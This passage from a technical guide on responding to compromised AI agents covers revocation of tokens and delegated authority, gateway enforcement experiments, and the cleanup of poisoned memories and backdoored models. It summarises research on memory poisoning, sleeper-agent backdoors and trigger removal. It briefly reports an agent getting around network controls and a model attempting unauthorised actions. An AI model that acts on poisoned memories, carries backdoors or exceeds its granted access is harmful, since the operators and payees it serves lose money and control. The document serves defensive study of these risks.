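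A stream can also stop carrying events. The sender should hold events while a stream is paused, though it may drop some, and it holds none while the stream is disabled. The sender may pause, disable or delete a stream if the receiver has been inactive for too long, and receiving pushed events does not count as activity. A stream used only for revocations might carry no events for months, so the company should regularly request the framework's test event. A successful test shows that events reach the receiver, but not that the gateways act on them.

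A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events themselves. A "session revoked" event can end one session or every session that matches a description, such as a particular user on a particular device. A "credential change" event reports that someone has changed or revoked a credential. The profile covers "robotic" users, so it can apply to agents. Its list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys or OAuth tokens, so the sender and receiver would have to agree on how to describe those.

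A company buying gateways should also ask which events they support. The draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) requires a compliant product to support only one of session revocation, credential changes and changes in a device's compliance with security rules. A compliant gateway might therefore be unable to process a session revocation. The draft also does not require a receiver to report whether it enforced an event.

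Microsoft aims for its CAEP-based system to respond almost immediately, but warns that events may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. In that time, an agent making 50 calls a minute could make 750. Because events can now end access early, Microsoft lets tokens in this system last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). If an event is lost and only expiry can stop the agent, it could make 84,000 calls with a new 28-hour token, compared with 4,500 with a 90-minute one.

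### Global token revocation

Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, proposes a revocation request that identifies a user instead of a token, so the company can request revocation of tokens it has never seen. The issuer must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing more. It should also invalidate access tokens, but this is optional because some issuers cannot.

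The issuer replies with the code 204, which means only that it has started the revocation. Sending the requester a "session revoked" event when it has finished is also optional. Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the standards body, though some companies already offer something similar. The endpoint in Auth0's *Global Token Revocation* revokes refresh tokens and session cookies but not access tokens. Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* lists Microsoft 365 and several other Microsoft products as only partly supported, because existing sessions continue until their access tokens expire or the user signs out.

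The proposal suits people better than agents. If the travel agent works with an employee's tokens, revoking everything in her name logs her out too. If the agent has its own account, its software may be able to log in again on its own, so the company still needs to disable its registration first. The request could also be abused, since anyone able to send it can log people out of all their devices. Parecki recommends giving the sender a credential that can only be used for this request.

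### From the issuer's record to prevented effects

A responder could mistake a 202 or a 204 for proof that the revocation has worked. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the process into six stages to show what each signal proves.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1, queued | The sender has stored a signed event for delivery |
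| C2, transport acknowledged | The receiver has replied to a pushed event or confirmed a polled one |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified and stored the event |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway on the list has stored a block and returned a receipt |
| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden call through those gateways has changed anything during a set period |

For a permission e and an observation window W, they call a revocation complete when

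Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g on the list, C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W).

C1 to C3 do not appear in the formula. They help responders find where a revocation got stuck, but Liu and colleagues prove that no amount of evidence from C0 to C3 can establish that it worked.

A program that monitors a revocation only until the receiver stores the event cannot determine whether the revocation is complete. After that point, all the gateways might install the block and refuse the agent's calls, or the connection between the receiver and one gateway might fail and that gateway might let a payment through. The program has the same evidence in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it answers "complete", it is wrong in the second case, and if it doesn't, it cannot certify the first. To certify revocations correctly, it needs evidence from the gateways and the services behind them,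 or a justified assumption about the gateways, such as that they refuse all calls after losing contact.

### A stored revocation that never reached the gateways

To test this, Liu and colleagues used 16 Amazon servers. Eight ran gateways, and the rest ran the open-source login server Keycloak, two receivers, a file service, a database and the test equipment. Receiver A passed events to four gateways and receiver B to the other four. The test sent 225 calls that the gateways should refuse after a revocation, 113 to A's gateways and 112 to B's. Each call that got through created a file or a database row.

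In every round, Keycloak ended a real login session and pushed the event to both receivers. The fault was a firewall rule that blocked only B's connections to its four gateways. B could still receive events, and its gateways could still accept calls and reach the file service and database. A general outage therefore could not have caused a refused call.

| Condition | Receiver B | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect in each round |
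|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Replied 202 and stored the event | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |
| B cut off from its gateways | Replied 202 and stored the event | 0 of 4 | 112 of 225 (49.78%) |
| Connection restored | Still had the stored event | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |

Liu and colleagues ran 30 rounds, set up the system again on separate servers and ran another 30. All 60 rounds gave the same results, and in total 6,720 calls took effect after B had acknowledged and stored a revocation. The researchers counted the effects by inspecting the files and the database rather than relying on the gateways' reports.

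The 49.78 percent follows from the layout, and Liu and colleagues had predicted it before the test because B's gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls. If B had served only one gateway, the figure would have been about an eighth. The experiment therefore shows what this fault does, but even 60 identical rounds cannot show how often it happens in real systems. All the servers were in one cloud region, Keycloak's event feature was experimental, and Liu and colleagues had written the receivers and gateways themselves. When they replaced the blocking software with a widely used policy engine, on a single machine, 112 of 225 calls again took effect. Real deployments could have other faults, such as a gateway that stores the block but keeps using an older copy of its permissions.

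Adding polling as a backup would not have fixed the fault, because polling returns only events that the receiver has not yet acknowledged, and B had already acknowledged this one in the main experiment. B's gateway did refuse all 225 calls in a separate test, but there B polled for the event instead of receiving it by push. A useful backup would resend the event when a gateway's receipt is missing, or let gateways read a log of revocations directly.

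### What a live agent did with the extra time

The main experiment replayed a fixed list of calls, so Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent attempted ten file and database tasks from a public benchmark, each twice with normal revocation and twice with the fault. Keycloak ended the session just after the agent's first tool call, before the agent received the result.

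With normal revocation, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 runs, and the gateway refused them all. In the other three runs it stopped after its first call. With the fault, it made 344 more calls across 18 runs. All of them went through, and 145 changed a file or the database.

The agent chose its own calls and many of them changed nothing, so these figures do not mean that a failed revocation lets 42 percent of an agent's calls do harm. The agent also completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs, including those without a revocation, so the results are weak evidence of how a competent agent would behave. After a refusal, the tested agent usually gave up quickly, averaging fewer than two further calls per run, compared with 19 when nothing stopped it. A more capable agent might keep trying, as OpenAI's did when it found a way around network controls. If it tried every gateway, it would eventually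 find one that had missed the revocation.

### Gateways that nobody can reach

Better delivery can fix many of these faults, but no protocol can get a revocation to a gateway that is completely cut off. The gateway cannot distinguish a revocation that failed to arrive from one that was never issued. The only safeguard is a rule, set in advance, for how long the gateway may keep allowing calls without fresh confirmation.

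The strictest rule is to check every call with the issuer and fail closed if there is no answer. Liu and colleagues simulated this rule on 1,000 gateways, with 20 percent cut off from the normal source of revocations. It reduced availability for legitimate agents by 20 percent and used 600 messages per gateway.

The alternative is to accept a bounded delay, in which a gateway relies on its last confirmation for a limited time and then fails closed. *VERA* recommends budgeting for the calls this allows. As with Parakhin's periodic checks, the maximum number of calls is the agent's call rate multiplied by the sum of the confirmation's lifetime and the delay in delivering the revocation. The two are added because a gateway may renew its confirmation just before the revocation reaches the server that issues confirmations. With 50 calls a minute, two-minute confirmations and a 30-second delay,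 the agent could make 125 more calls. Deochake's heartbeats limit the delay in the same way. The travel company might accept 125 flight searches but require a fresh check for every payment.

A second route for revocations makes it less likely that a gateway will have to wait for its limit. In the same simulation, gateways that checked a signed log every ten seconds allowed an average of 50.5 unauthorised calls each and used 6 messages. A system that pushed revocation events to gateways and repaired missed ones through other gateways and a readable log allowed 0.9 calls and used 8 messages. With half the gateways cut off from the normal source, this system allowed 1.7 calls but used 9.5 messages, more than the maximum of 8.1 that Liu and colleagues had set beforehand. They count this as a failure, but many companies would accept three or four more messages per gateway to prevent 49 unauthorised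 calls. The advantage disappears if the same fault blocks both routes. The simulation also used simplified models of each method and did not test real products.

While a gateway is unreachable, responders can ask the service behind it to refuse its traffic. They can also pause the affected tasks until the gateway returns a receipt.

### A test of completion

The travel company can turn the formula for completion into a procedure to rehearse in drills.

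1. **List the gateways before sending the revocation.** The list should include every copy, so both payment gateways need their own entry. Nobody should remove a gateway from the list later because it failed to respond.
2. **Collect a receipt from each gateway.** The receipt should identify the gateway, the revocation event and the permission it blocked, and give the time. The gateway should send it only after storing the block permanently, so that a restart does not undo it.
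3. **Make trial calls with the old credentials.** Responders should test every gateway directly with each old credential, trying both a harmless read and a reversible write, such as a one-dollar payment to a test account. Two credentials and eight gateways make 32 calls. A test agent with valid access should make the same calls and succeed, because otherwise the refusals might come from an outage or a mistyped request.
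4. **Look for effects at their destination.** Responders should check the payment provider's and airline's own records for the trial calls and for anything else that the old agent did. A gateway that wrongly allows a call may also report it wrongly.
5. **Keep watching for a fixed period.** Liu and colleagues require the company to set the window in advance and not close it early, but they do not recommend a length. A reasonable minimum is the longest time for which a gateway can rely on an old confirmation, plus the time a service takes to show changes in its records. If these are two minutes and ten minutes, and the last receipt arrives at 9:15, the window should stay open until at least 9:27. Since the old login token expires at ten, waiting until then is safer, in case a gateway restarts from an old copy. Responders should repeat the trial calls just before the window closes.

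The company should call the revocation complete only if every gateway has returned a receipt, every trial call has failed, the records show no forbidden effects, and the window has closed. If a receipt is missing, enforcement is only partial. If the receipts are complete but records of effects are missing, the result is indeterminate. An effect after the revocation makes the result a violation. A late receipt does not change that, because the payment has already gone through.

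Liu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones in eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a revocation as complete once the receiver had stored it gave the wrong answer in seven cases, and relying on gateway receipts alone was wrong in five. The full rule was right in all eight. Because the researchers designed the cases themselves, the results illustrate why each requirement matters but do not measure accuracy in practice. The procedure should be fast enough to use, since their program stored receipts from 1,024 gateways in under four seconds.

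Even a complete result covers only the listed gateways, the tested calls and the chosen window. The hotel payment queued for noon still needs a separate barrier.

The procedure is harder to apply to outside services. An airline is unlikely to provide a receipt for each of its servers, and the company may not be able to choose which server answers a trial call. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a single trial call would have had about an even chance of meeting a refusal while half the gateways were still open. If a fraction f of the servers has missed the revocation, and each call reaches a server at random, the probability that n calls all fail to reveal the problem is

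(1 − f)^n.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding the problem, the company needs 5 calls if half the servers are out of date and 23 if one in eight is. If only one server in a hundred has missed the revocation, 23 calls will fail to find it about four times in five.

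## Revoking authority passed on to other agents

The hotel helper may still be working even when every gateway refuses the travel agent. The travel agent gave it authority to book rooms, and the helper may have passed some of that authority on to other agents. The company has to work out which of these agents should stop.

To do this, it can draw each grant as an arrow from the party that gives authority to the agent that receives it. An agent has authority if the company can reach it by following the arrows. Suppose there are six:

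- company → travel agent
- company → events agent
- travel agent → taxi agent
- travel agent → hotel helper
- events agent → hotel helper
- hotel helper → payment agent, which belongs to the hotel chain

### Stopping too many agents, or too few

The company no longer wants the travel agent to use the hotel helper, so it withdraws that one grant. The helper and the payment agent below it should keep working, because the events agent still authorises the helper. A simple rule that stops the agent that received the grant and everything below it would stop both. This is over-revocation, and a conference could lose its rooms because of a change in the travel team.

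Now suppose the events agent had never authorised the helper. Withdrawing the travel agent's grant should then stop both the helper and the payment agent. But the company's login server may have records only of the company's own agents, in which case it stops the helper but not the payment agent, which can keep charging the company. This failure, called under-revocation, is a realistic risk because, as *VERA* points out, organisations usually handle revocation within their own systems.

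### Working out who should stop

Liu, Yu and Jiang propose a rule in *VERA* that avoids both errors. The company takes the agents it can reach before the cut and subtracts those it can still reach afterwards. If G is the graph of grants and R is the set of grants removed, the agents that should stop are

T(R, G) = reach(G) − reach(G without R).

An agent should stop only if every chain of grants leading to it includes a grant that the company has removed. At the start of the travel example, the company can reach all five agents through chains of grants.

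| Grants removed | Agents still reachable | Agents that should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agent → helper | All five | None |
| Events agent → helper | All five | None |
| Both of the helper's grants | Travel, events, taxi | Helper, payment |
| Company → travel agent | Events, helper, payment | Travel, taxi |
| Helper → payment agent | Travel, events, taxi, helper | Payment |

Removing one of the helper's grants stops no agents, but removing both stops the helper and the payment agent. A system that calculates each revocation separately from the original graph and then combines the results would therefore leave both agents running. This could happen if the travel and events teams withdrew their grants at the same moment during an incident. Handling the revocations one after the other gives the right result, provided the second calculation starts from the graph left by the first.

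The researchers tested the faulty shortcut 39,991 times on random graphs of 80 agents, removing two to four grants at a time. It missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the tests, and five in the worst case. The graphs were artificial, so the rate in real companies may be quite different.

### How much difference the rule makes

Liu, Yu and Jiang also tried the rule on workflows they had built in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, recorded which agent called which, and turned those calls into signed grants. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one grantor, and 8 combinations shared an agent across organisations.

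The comparison used 320 withdrawals from the resulting 500 traces, each taking a grant from an agent that still had another. The proposed rule kept that agent running every time, while the cruder rule of stopping everything below the withdrawn grant stopped it every time. But both results follow from the definitions of the rules. The repeated runs were also deterministic, so the 320 cases probably amount to only 16 different ones.

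In a wider comparison of 1,960 revocations, stopping every agent below the point of revocation was right in 35.7 percent of cases, and stopping only those within one organisation was right in 49.0 percent. The second rule missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation.

The researchers had chosen those workflows themselves, so they also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. Of the 47 graphs they extracted from the code, 31 had a step with more than one arrow leading to it. Only 18 graphs had no loops and could be tested. In those graphs, stopping everything below the cut was wrong for 54.9 percent of the arrows. The arrows show routes a program might take, which are not quite the same as permissions, but they suggest that shared agents are common enough to matter.

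The hotel chain also needs to check the company's answer without holding the whole graph or asking a central service. In *VERA*, each grantor signs its grants, and each agent's operator signs a complete list of the grants the agent has accepted. Without that list, a dishonest issuer could make a working agent appear cut off by leaving out one of its grants. The test program rejected all 260 attempts to do this. For 2,000 agents, working out which ones should stop took about two milliseconds, and checking the evidence took just under half a second. The method depends on operators signing truthful lists and on the revocation reaching the hotel chain.

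### When one surviving grant is not enough

A surviving grant may cover less than the one the company withdrew. Suppose the travel agent lets the helper reserve rooms and pay for them, while the events agent lets it only reserve them. If the company withdraws the travel agent's grant, the helper should lose permission to pay but still be able to reserve rooms. The company therefore needs a separate graph for each permission.

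Joint approval is harder to handle because the rule treats any one chain of grants as sufficient. Suppose the helper may pay a large deposit only if the travel and events agents both approve. If the travel agent withdraws its approval, a chain of grants still connects the company to the helper through the events agent, so the rule would let the helper pay the deposit with only one approval. *VERA* explicitly excludes policies that require joint approval.

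Zhu and Wang's record of sufficient grants for each job does cover them. A permission lasts only while at least one of the smallest sufficient sets of grants is complete.

| Approval required | Sufficient sets | If the travel agent withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Either travel or events | {travel}, {events} | Permission continues through {events} |
| Both travel and events | {travel, events} | Permission ends |
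| Any two of travel, events and finance | {travel, events}, {travel, finance}, {events, finance} | Permission continues through {events, finance} |

These lists can get long. A policy requiring any five of ten approvals has 252 sufficient sets, although a program could check a policy that simple by counting the remaining approvals. A complete set lets the helper start new work, but jobs it began under the old grant still need the fresh authorisation described earlier.

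### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

If a thief copies the helper's private key, withdrawing the travel agent's grant does little, because the thief can use the events agent's grant instead. The thief can also delegate the helper's authority to agents the company doesn't know about. The company therefore has to remove the helper and every grant it has received or made. This also stops the payment agent, whose only authority came through the helper.

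*VERA* accepts that removing a whole agent is the right response to a stolen key. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) similarly recommends revoking the tokens bound to the stolen key, or letting them expire if they are short-lived. The events team temporarily loses its helper but can authorise it again under a new key.

The formula also counts the helper as authorised if a malicious email has hijacked it, because its grant from the events agent is still valid. But a hijacked agent will misuse any grant it has, and the graph records only who authorised whom, not which agents are sound. If the travel agent was hijacked instead, the formula leaves the helper running, but the company may still need to suspend the helper because the two agents share a memory.

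### Why a list of current permissions is too little

A company can make these calculations only if it has recorded the grants themselves. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has scheduled a data export. In one version, an organisation authorises a manager agent, which authorises the exporting agent. In the other, the organisation has also authorised the exporting agent directly. If the organisation revokes the manager's grant, the export must stop in the first version but should go ahead in the second. A list of current permissions isn't enough to decide which is right, because it would be identical in both versions before the revocation.

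In a chain of N agents, there are N(N − 1)/2 such hidden differences, each an extra grant that would leave everyone's current access unchanged but could affect the outcome of a later revocation. An exact record therefore needs at least N(N − 1)/2 bits for each permission. For 1,000 agents, this is 499,500 bits, or about 62 kilobytes, so storage should not be a problem.

Leaving a language model to keep the record of grants is riskier. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 pairs of cases with the same current access but opposite correct answers. With the full history, it got both cases right in 30 of 32 pairs. With a 256-token summary, it got no pair right, and could not have, because the two cases in each pair had identical summaries. In another test, two open-weight models kept their own notes on the grants, with enough space for an exact record. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right from its notes and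 Gemma got 61, compared with 94 and 88 when the researchers supplied the exact record.

The record of authority and the decision to allow an action should therefore be kept outside the agent. In a run of 128 cases where Qwen's own judgement was final, it attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all of them took effect. In a separate run of 128 cases, Qwen again attempted eight, but a gate that checked each action against the true record stopped them all.

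The record should also show what happens to the grants an agent has made when that agent is cut off. Choi and colleagues distinguish systems that delete such grants from systems that keep them dormant. If the company removes both grants to the helper but keeps the helper's grant to the payment agent on file, authorising the helper again later will also restore the payment agent's authority. After a compromise, deletion is safer, because someone then has to approve each grant again.

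### Draft standards for chains of agents

The OAuth revocation standard deals with one token at a time. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a request that names an agent and specifies how far down the delegation chain to revoke authority. A depth of 0 revokes only that agent's authority, and −1 also revokes the authority of every agent below it. The reply gives more information than the existing standard provides, listing the agents affected and any failures.

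The draft doesn't mention agents with more than one grantor. Suppose the company wants to stop the travel agent, and the server stops every agent within the chosen depth. By the formula, only the travel and taxi agents should stop. A depth of 0 leaves the taxi agent running, a depth of 1 also stops the helper, and −1 stops the payment agent too, so no depth stops only the right agents. Because the request names an agent instead of a grant, it suits a stolen key better than a change in one team's arrangements. The draft's security section contains only "TBD", and the draft expired after six months, on October 29, 2026.

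*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that several dozen individual drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, now deal with some part of agent identity or delegation. In June 2026, the IETF's OAuth group made agents acting for users an explicit part of its work.

### Tokens that the issuer has never seen

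Some of these drafts let an agent delegate without contacting the issuer. In Niyikiza's design, the agent writes a token with permissions no broader than its own, signs it and passes it on. A service checks the whole chain of tokens using the original issuer's public key. This is fast and works during an outage, but the issuer has no record of the new tokens, so it cannot list them for revocation.

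According to a whitepaper on agent identity described in the OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), revocation in such systems is largely unsolved. If a user revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear way to pass the revocation immediately down a chain of tokens that agents have narrowed offline. Niyikiza leaves revocation of individual tokens out of the design and considers this limitation inherent in offline checking.

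*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) offers a partial solution. Each token contains a fingerprint of the token above it, so nobody can attach it to a different chain. Services keep a copy of a list of revoked tokens and refuse any chain that contains one. If the company revokes the token that the travel agent gave the helper, the hotel chain refuses requests that rely on it, including those from agents further down. The hotel chain still accepts the helper's requests under the events agent's token. Where a single chain is sufficient, this gives the same result as the formula in *VERA*, and nobody needs a complete list of the tokens below the revoked one.

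Asor acknowledges that a service may still accept a revoked token until it fetches the updated list. Giving helpers tokens that last two minutes would not necessarily limit the damage, because a hijacked travel agent could keep making new ones until its own token expired. The lifetime of the travel agent's token therefore matters more than the lifetime of the helpers' tokens.

Sweeney avoids stale lists by sending every delegation and every use of a credential through a central server. The server must invalidate a revoked token within one second and everything below it in the delegation chain within five seconds. Sweeney criticizes existing standards because none can stop a whole chain in under a second, but the five-second limit doesn't guarantee that either. The server also has to stay available, and it can stop only the agents that use it.

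Revoking delegated authority is hardest between companies that have no shared server. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) calls the conflict between offline checking and timely revocation "a central tension". Reece would require each service to set a maximum age for its revocation data and to fail safe when the data is older than that, much like a gateway that has lost contact with the issuer.

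## Rebuilding the agent and deciding whether to trust it again

The company has stopped the travel agent, its queued work and its helper. Employees still need flights, so somebody will soon ask to turn the agent back on. Giving new credentials to an agent that is still compromised would repeat Salesloft's mistake of reconnecting Drift before anyone had cleared its systems.

The company should start with the server and work upwards. A thief who still controls the server can poison the agent's memory again as soon as staff have cleaned it.

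### Host, tools and instructions

The host is the computer or cloud server that runs the agent. Unfamiliar processes, new user accounts and connections to unknown addresses are signs of corruption, but an attacker with full control can hide them and alter the logs, so replacing the host is safer than repairing it. Staff should build a new server from a stored image, keep the old disk for investigators, and copy across only data they have checked.

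The image used to rebuild the agent has to predate the intrusion, which may have begun long before any visible harm. In the Drift breach, even a backup from a month before the first thefts might not have been clean.

A tool or plug-in is suspect if its code, description or the addresses it contacts differ from what the company approved. The company can reinstall the last version it reviewed, unless the tool was malicious from the start. The company usually can't inspect a tool that another company runs, so it should either leave that tool disconnected until the supplier explains the change or find another supplier.

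The agent's instructions are the standing text that its developers give the model, such as a rule that limits spending. This is the easiest layer to check, because a person can read all of it and compare it with an approved copy stored where the agent cannot change it. Staff should replace altered instructions with that copy. If the instructions were unaltered and still allowed the harm, the developers have to write better ones and test them.

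### How false memories persist

Memory is harder to clean because the agent writes it and a false note can look like a true one. The usual sign of poisoning is odd behaviour that returns in new sessions, even after a restart.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's PDF with payment instructions valid only until June 30. The agent saves the instructions without the expiry date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. The researchers built 310 cases of poisoned memory and ran each in 24 configurations, combining two agent programs, four memory systems and three models. The agent first met the false content during an ordinary task, and a later request gave it a chance to act on what it had saved. The researchers also asked a separate copy of the poisoned agent to repair its memory, without telling it what was wrong.

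The false memory persisted in 84.2 percent of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3 percent. Where it persisted, the agents removed or neutralised it 86.3 percent of the time. But they kept all the memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5 percent of cases, and did both in 56.1 percent. With the same memory system (A-MEM) and the same model (GPT-5.5), repair succeeded 93 percent of the time in one agent program and 24 percent in the other. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, but the gap is large enough that a company should test its own combination of memory system, model and agent program before relying on it.

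Deleting poisoned memories works well once somebody has found them. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted a known poisoned item and ran the agent again, and over 90 percent of the poisoned answers became clean. Finding the poisoned memories is harder, because an attack can need very little poison. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that succeeded at least 80 percent of the time with less than 0.1 percent of the memories poisoned. Even at 0.1 percent, a random check of 200 memories would miss all the poison about 82 percent of the time.

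### Selective deletion from records of origin

A record of origin shows where a memory came from, when the agent saved it, and which later memories it derived from it. If an email from a hotel turns out to be malicious, staff can use these records to list everything the agent learned from the email, without judging each memory by its wording.

*memorywire* (2026) reports a test of this idea on PurgeBench, a benchmark that plants 30 false memories and scores each cleaning procedure by

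score = H(E, U) × R,

where E is the share of poison removed, U the share of useful memory kept, R the resistance to the poison returning, and H the harmonic mean. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. Software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, which is understandable, since a false bank account number looks like any other. The same author wrote the tool and the benchmark, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

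No automatic method succeeded against poison inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source without also wiping good memories. For example, an employee's note about a conference hotel might include the false account number. The memorywire tool sets such notes aside for a person to review.

Deleting the original note may also leave memories derived from it, such as a summary saying that hotels now prefer bank transfers. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied six memory systems after a source was deleted or corrected, or a tool that the memories relied on was changed. Between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected items remained available to the agent. The paper's method withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence and returns only items that pass a check. It left no affected items available, but only because the paper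 assumed complete records of where each item came from. After deletions, it could return only 22.4 percent of the repairable items in one benchmark and 5.1 percent in another.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps more. It traces everything that depends on the faulty memory but spares items that have another trusted source, much as *VERA* spares an agent that has another grant. It then reruns the steps that affect the agent's final answer. But one good source is enough to save a whole item. A plan that names a hotel and a bank account could survive because the calendar confirms the hotel, even if only the malicious email supplied the account.

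They compared methods on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, telling each method which memory was at fault. A case counted as recovered if the agent then gave the right answer. They later repeated the request in a fresh session to see whether the error returned. The last column below combines the two results.

| Method | Recovered at first | Wrong again later, among recovered cases | Good memories kept | Recovered and still right later |
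|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 33% |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 19% |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 68% |
| Trace dependencies and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 63% |
| Trace dependencies and rerun nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where their selective method does best. A company restoring an agent should care more about the last column, where rerunning nearly everything does best. Rerunning took 24 model calls per case instead of about 6, which is little extra work after a compromise. The test provides little evidence about cleaning up derived memories, because 141 of the 143 had other support and the method quarantined none.

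*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gently probing suspicious memories and letting them fade while good ones grow stronger. This gradual approach might suit a doubtful memory of a seat preference, but a false bank account has to be removed immediately.

### A memory marked as revoked can still be used

Some memory systems mark a withdrawn fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves evidence for investigators. But the agent may still use the fact unless the system checks for the mark when the agent searches its memory.

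Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an outdated rule and its replacement, then asked agents running on nine models to make a decision. Two configurations returned both rules and ranked the outdated one first. In 699 of 1,620 trials with these configurations (43.1 percent), agents took the unsafe action that the old rule allowed. They never took it in another 1,620 trials where the system left out records marked invalid. One of the two configurations was unsafe only because the researchers had switched off a filter that is normally on.

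Telling the model to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2 percent, because nothing in the text it received showed which rule was outdated. Three of the five systems recorded no revocation when the new rule appeared in ordinary prose. The rules in the experiment were outdated rather than malicious, but a poisoned note would reach the model in the same way if its mark were ignored. Staff should move suspect memories to a separate store that the agent cannot search.

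Retrieved documents need similar treatment. If the malicious email is still in the mailbox or the search index, the agent can read it and save the false account again. Staff should remove it from both and rebuild the index from documents they have checked.

### What restoring an old memory loses

Without records of where each note came from, the company may have to restore the whole memory from an earlier date. Suppose the false note entered three weeks before the alarm and the agent saves 40 notes a day. Restoring the last clean copy would remove the false note and about 840 others. It could also bring back errors that staff had since corrected. The agent would have no record of trips it had booked in those three weeks, so it might book them again.

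Companies often set targets for how quickly they must restore an ordinary system and how much recent data they can lose. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers had not quantified either target for agents. A sensible compromise is to restore the old copy, then add back newer memories from trusted sources and check them against the airline's and hotel's records.

### Whether a backdoored model can be cleaned

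A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), one backdoor made an agent transfer money when it encountered an internet address from a particular range. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger. If the agent still misbehaves on a new host with clean tools, approved instructions and an empty memory, the weights may be the cause.

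In 2024, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al.) showed that such behaviours could survive safety training. Training on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach the model to recognise its trigger better.

Detection has improved since then. A scanner that Microsoft announced in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tries to recover poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, and searches them for possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner offers no guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of detection with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one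 of the 512 texts that the researchers sampled from the model related to the backdoor.

Some removal methods do not require finding the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes planting a second, known backdoor and then training the model to drop it. Backdoors for the same task can change a model in similar ways, so removing the known one may also remove the unknown one. Huang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, with tool-based tasks. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the originals. Removing it then reduced the original attack's success rate to below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, planting a new one erased only about 36 percent of them.

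These are good results, but the researchers knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked, which a company normally can't do. In some experiments, the old trigger remained active but set off the new backdoor's action instead. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) likewise warns that stopping the original attack may leave the trigger active with a different output. Huang and colleagues found traces of trigger recognition inside the model even after a successful removal.

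Replacement is therefore the better choice when a clean model is available. A company that trained the model further on its own data can return to a version from before the suspect training and retrain it on checked data. If the model came from a supplier, the company needs a different version or supplier. Replacement may also be necessary without an attacker, as when OpenAI withdrew a family of models in 2026.

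Replacing one copy of the model isn't enough, because the company may have trained an expenses agent from the same model, merged it with another, or used its answers to train a smaller one. A backdoor can pass to these descendants, and further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a recovery covers only the descendants someone has discovered. The company's registry should therefore record the parent model and training data of every model the company uses, so that staff can find and suspend all descendants of a suspect model.

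### Old snapshots and revived permissions

Restoring an old snapshot of an agent can bring back a retired identity if services recognise the agent only by a fingerprint of its software. The snapshot may also include a list of permissions the company has since withdrawn, or a record of how much the agent could still spend when it was taken.

Suppose the company lets the agent spend a total of $5,000 on hotels. The company takes a snapshot on Sunday, before the agent has spent anything. By Tuesday the agent has spent $3,800. If the company then restores Sunday's snapshot and the agent relies on the spending total recorded in it, the agent can spend another $5,000, for a total of $8,800.

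In their paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping the agent's software separate from its authority. A ledger outside the agent gives each newly created or restored version a generation number that never repeats. In simplified form, the version's identity is

identity = hash(software, generation number, parent, grant).

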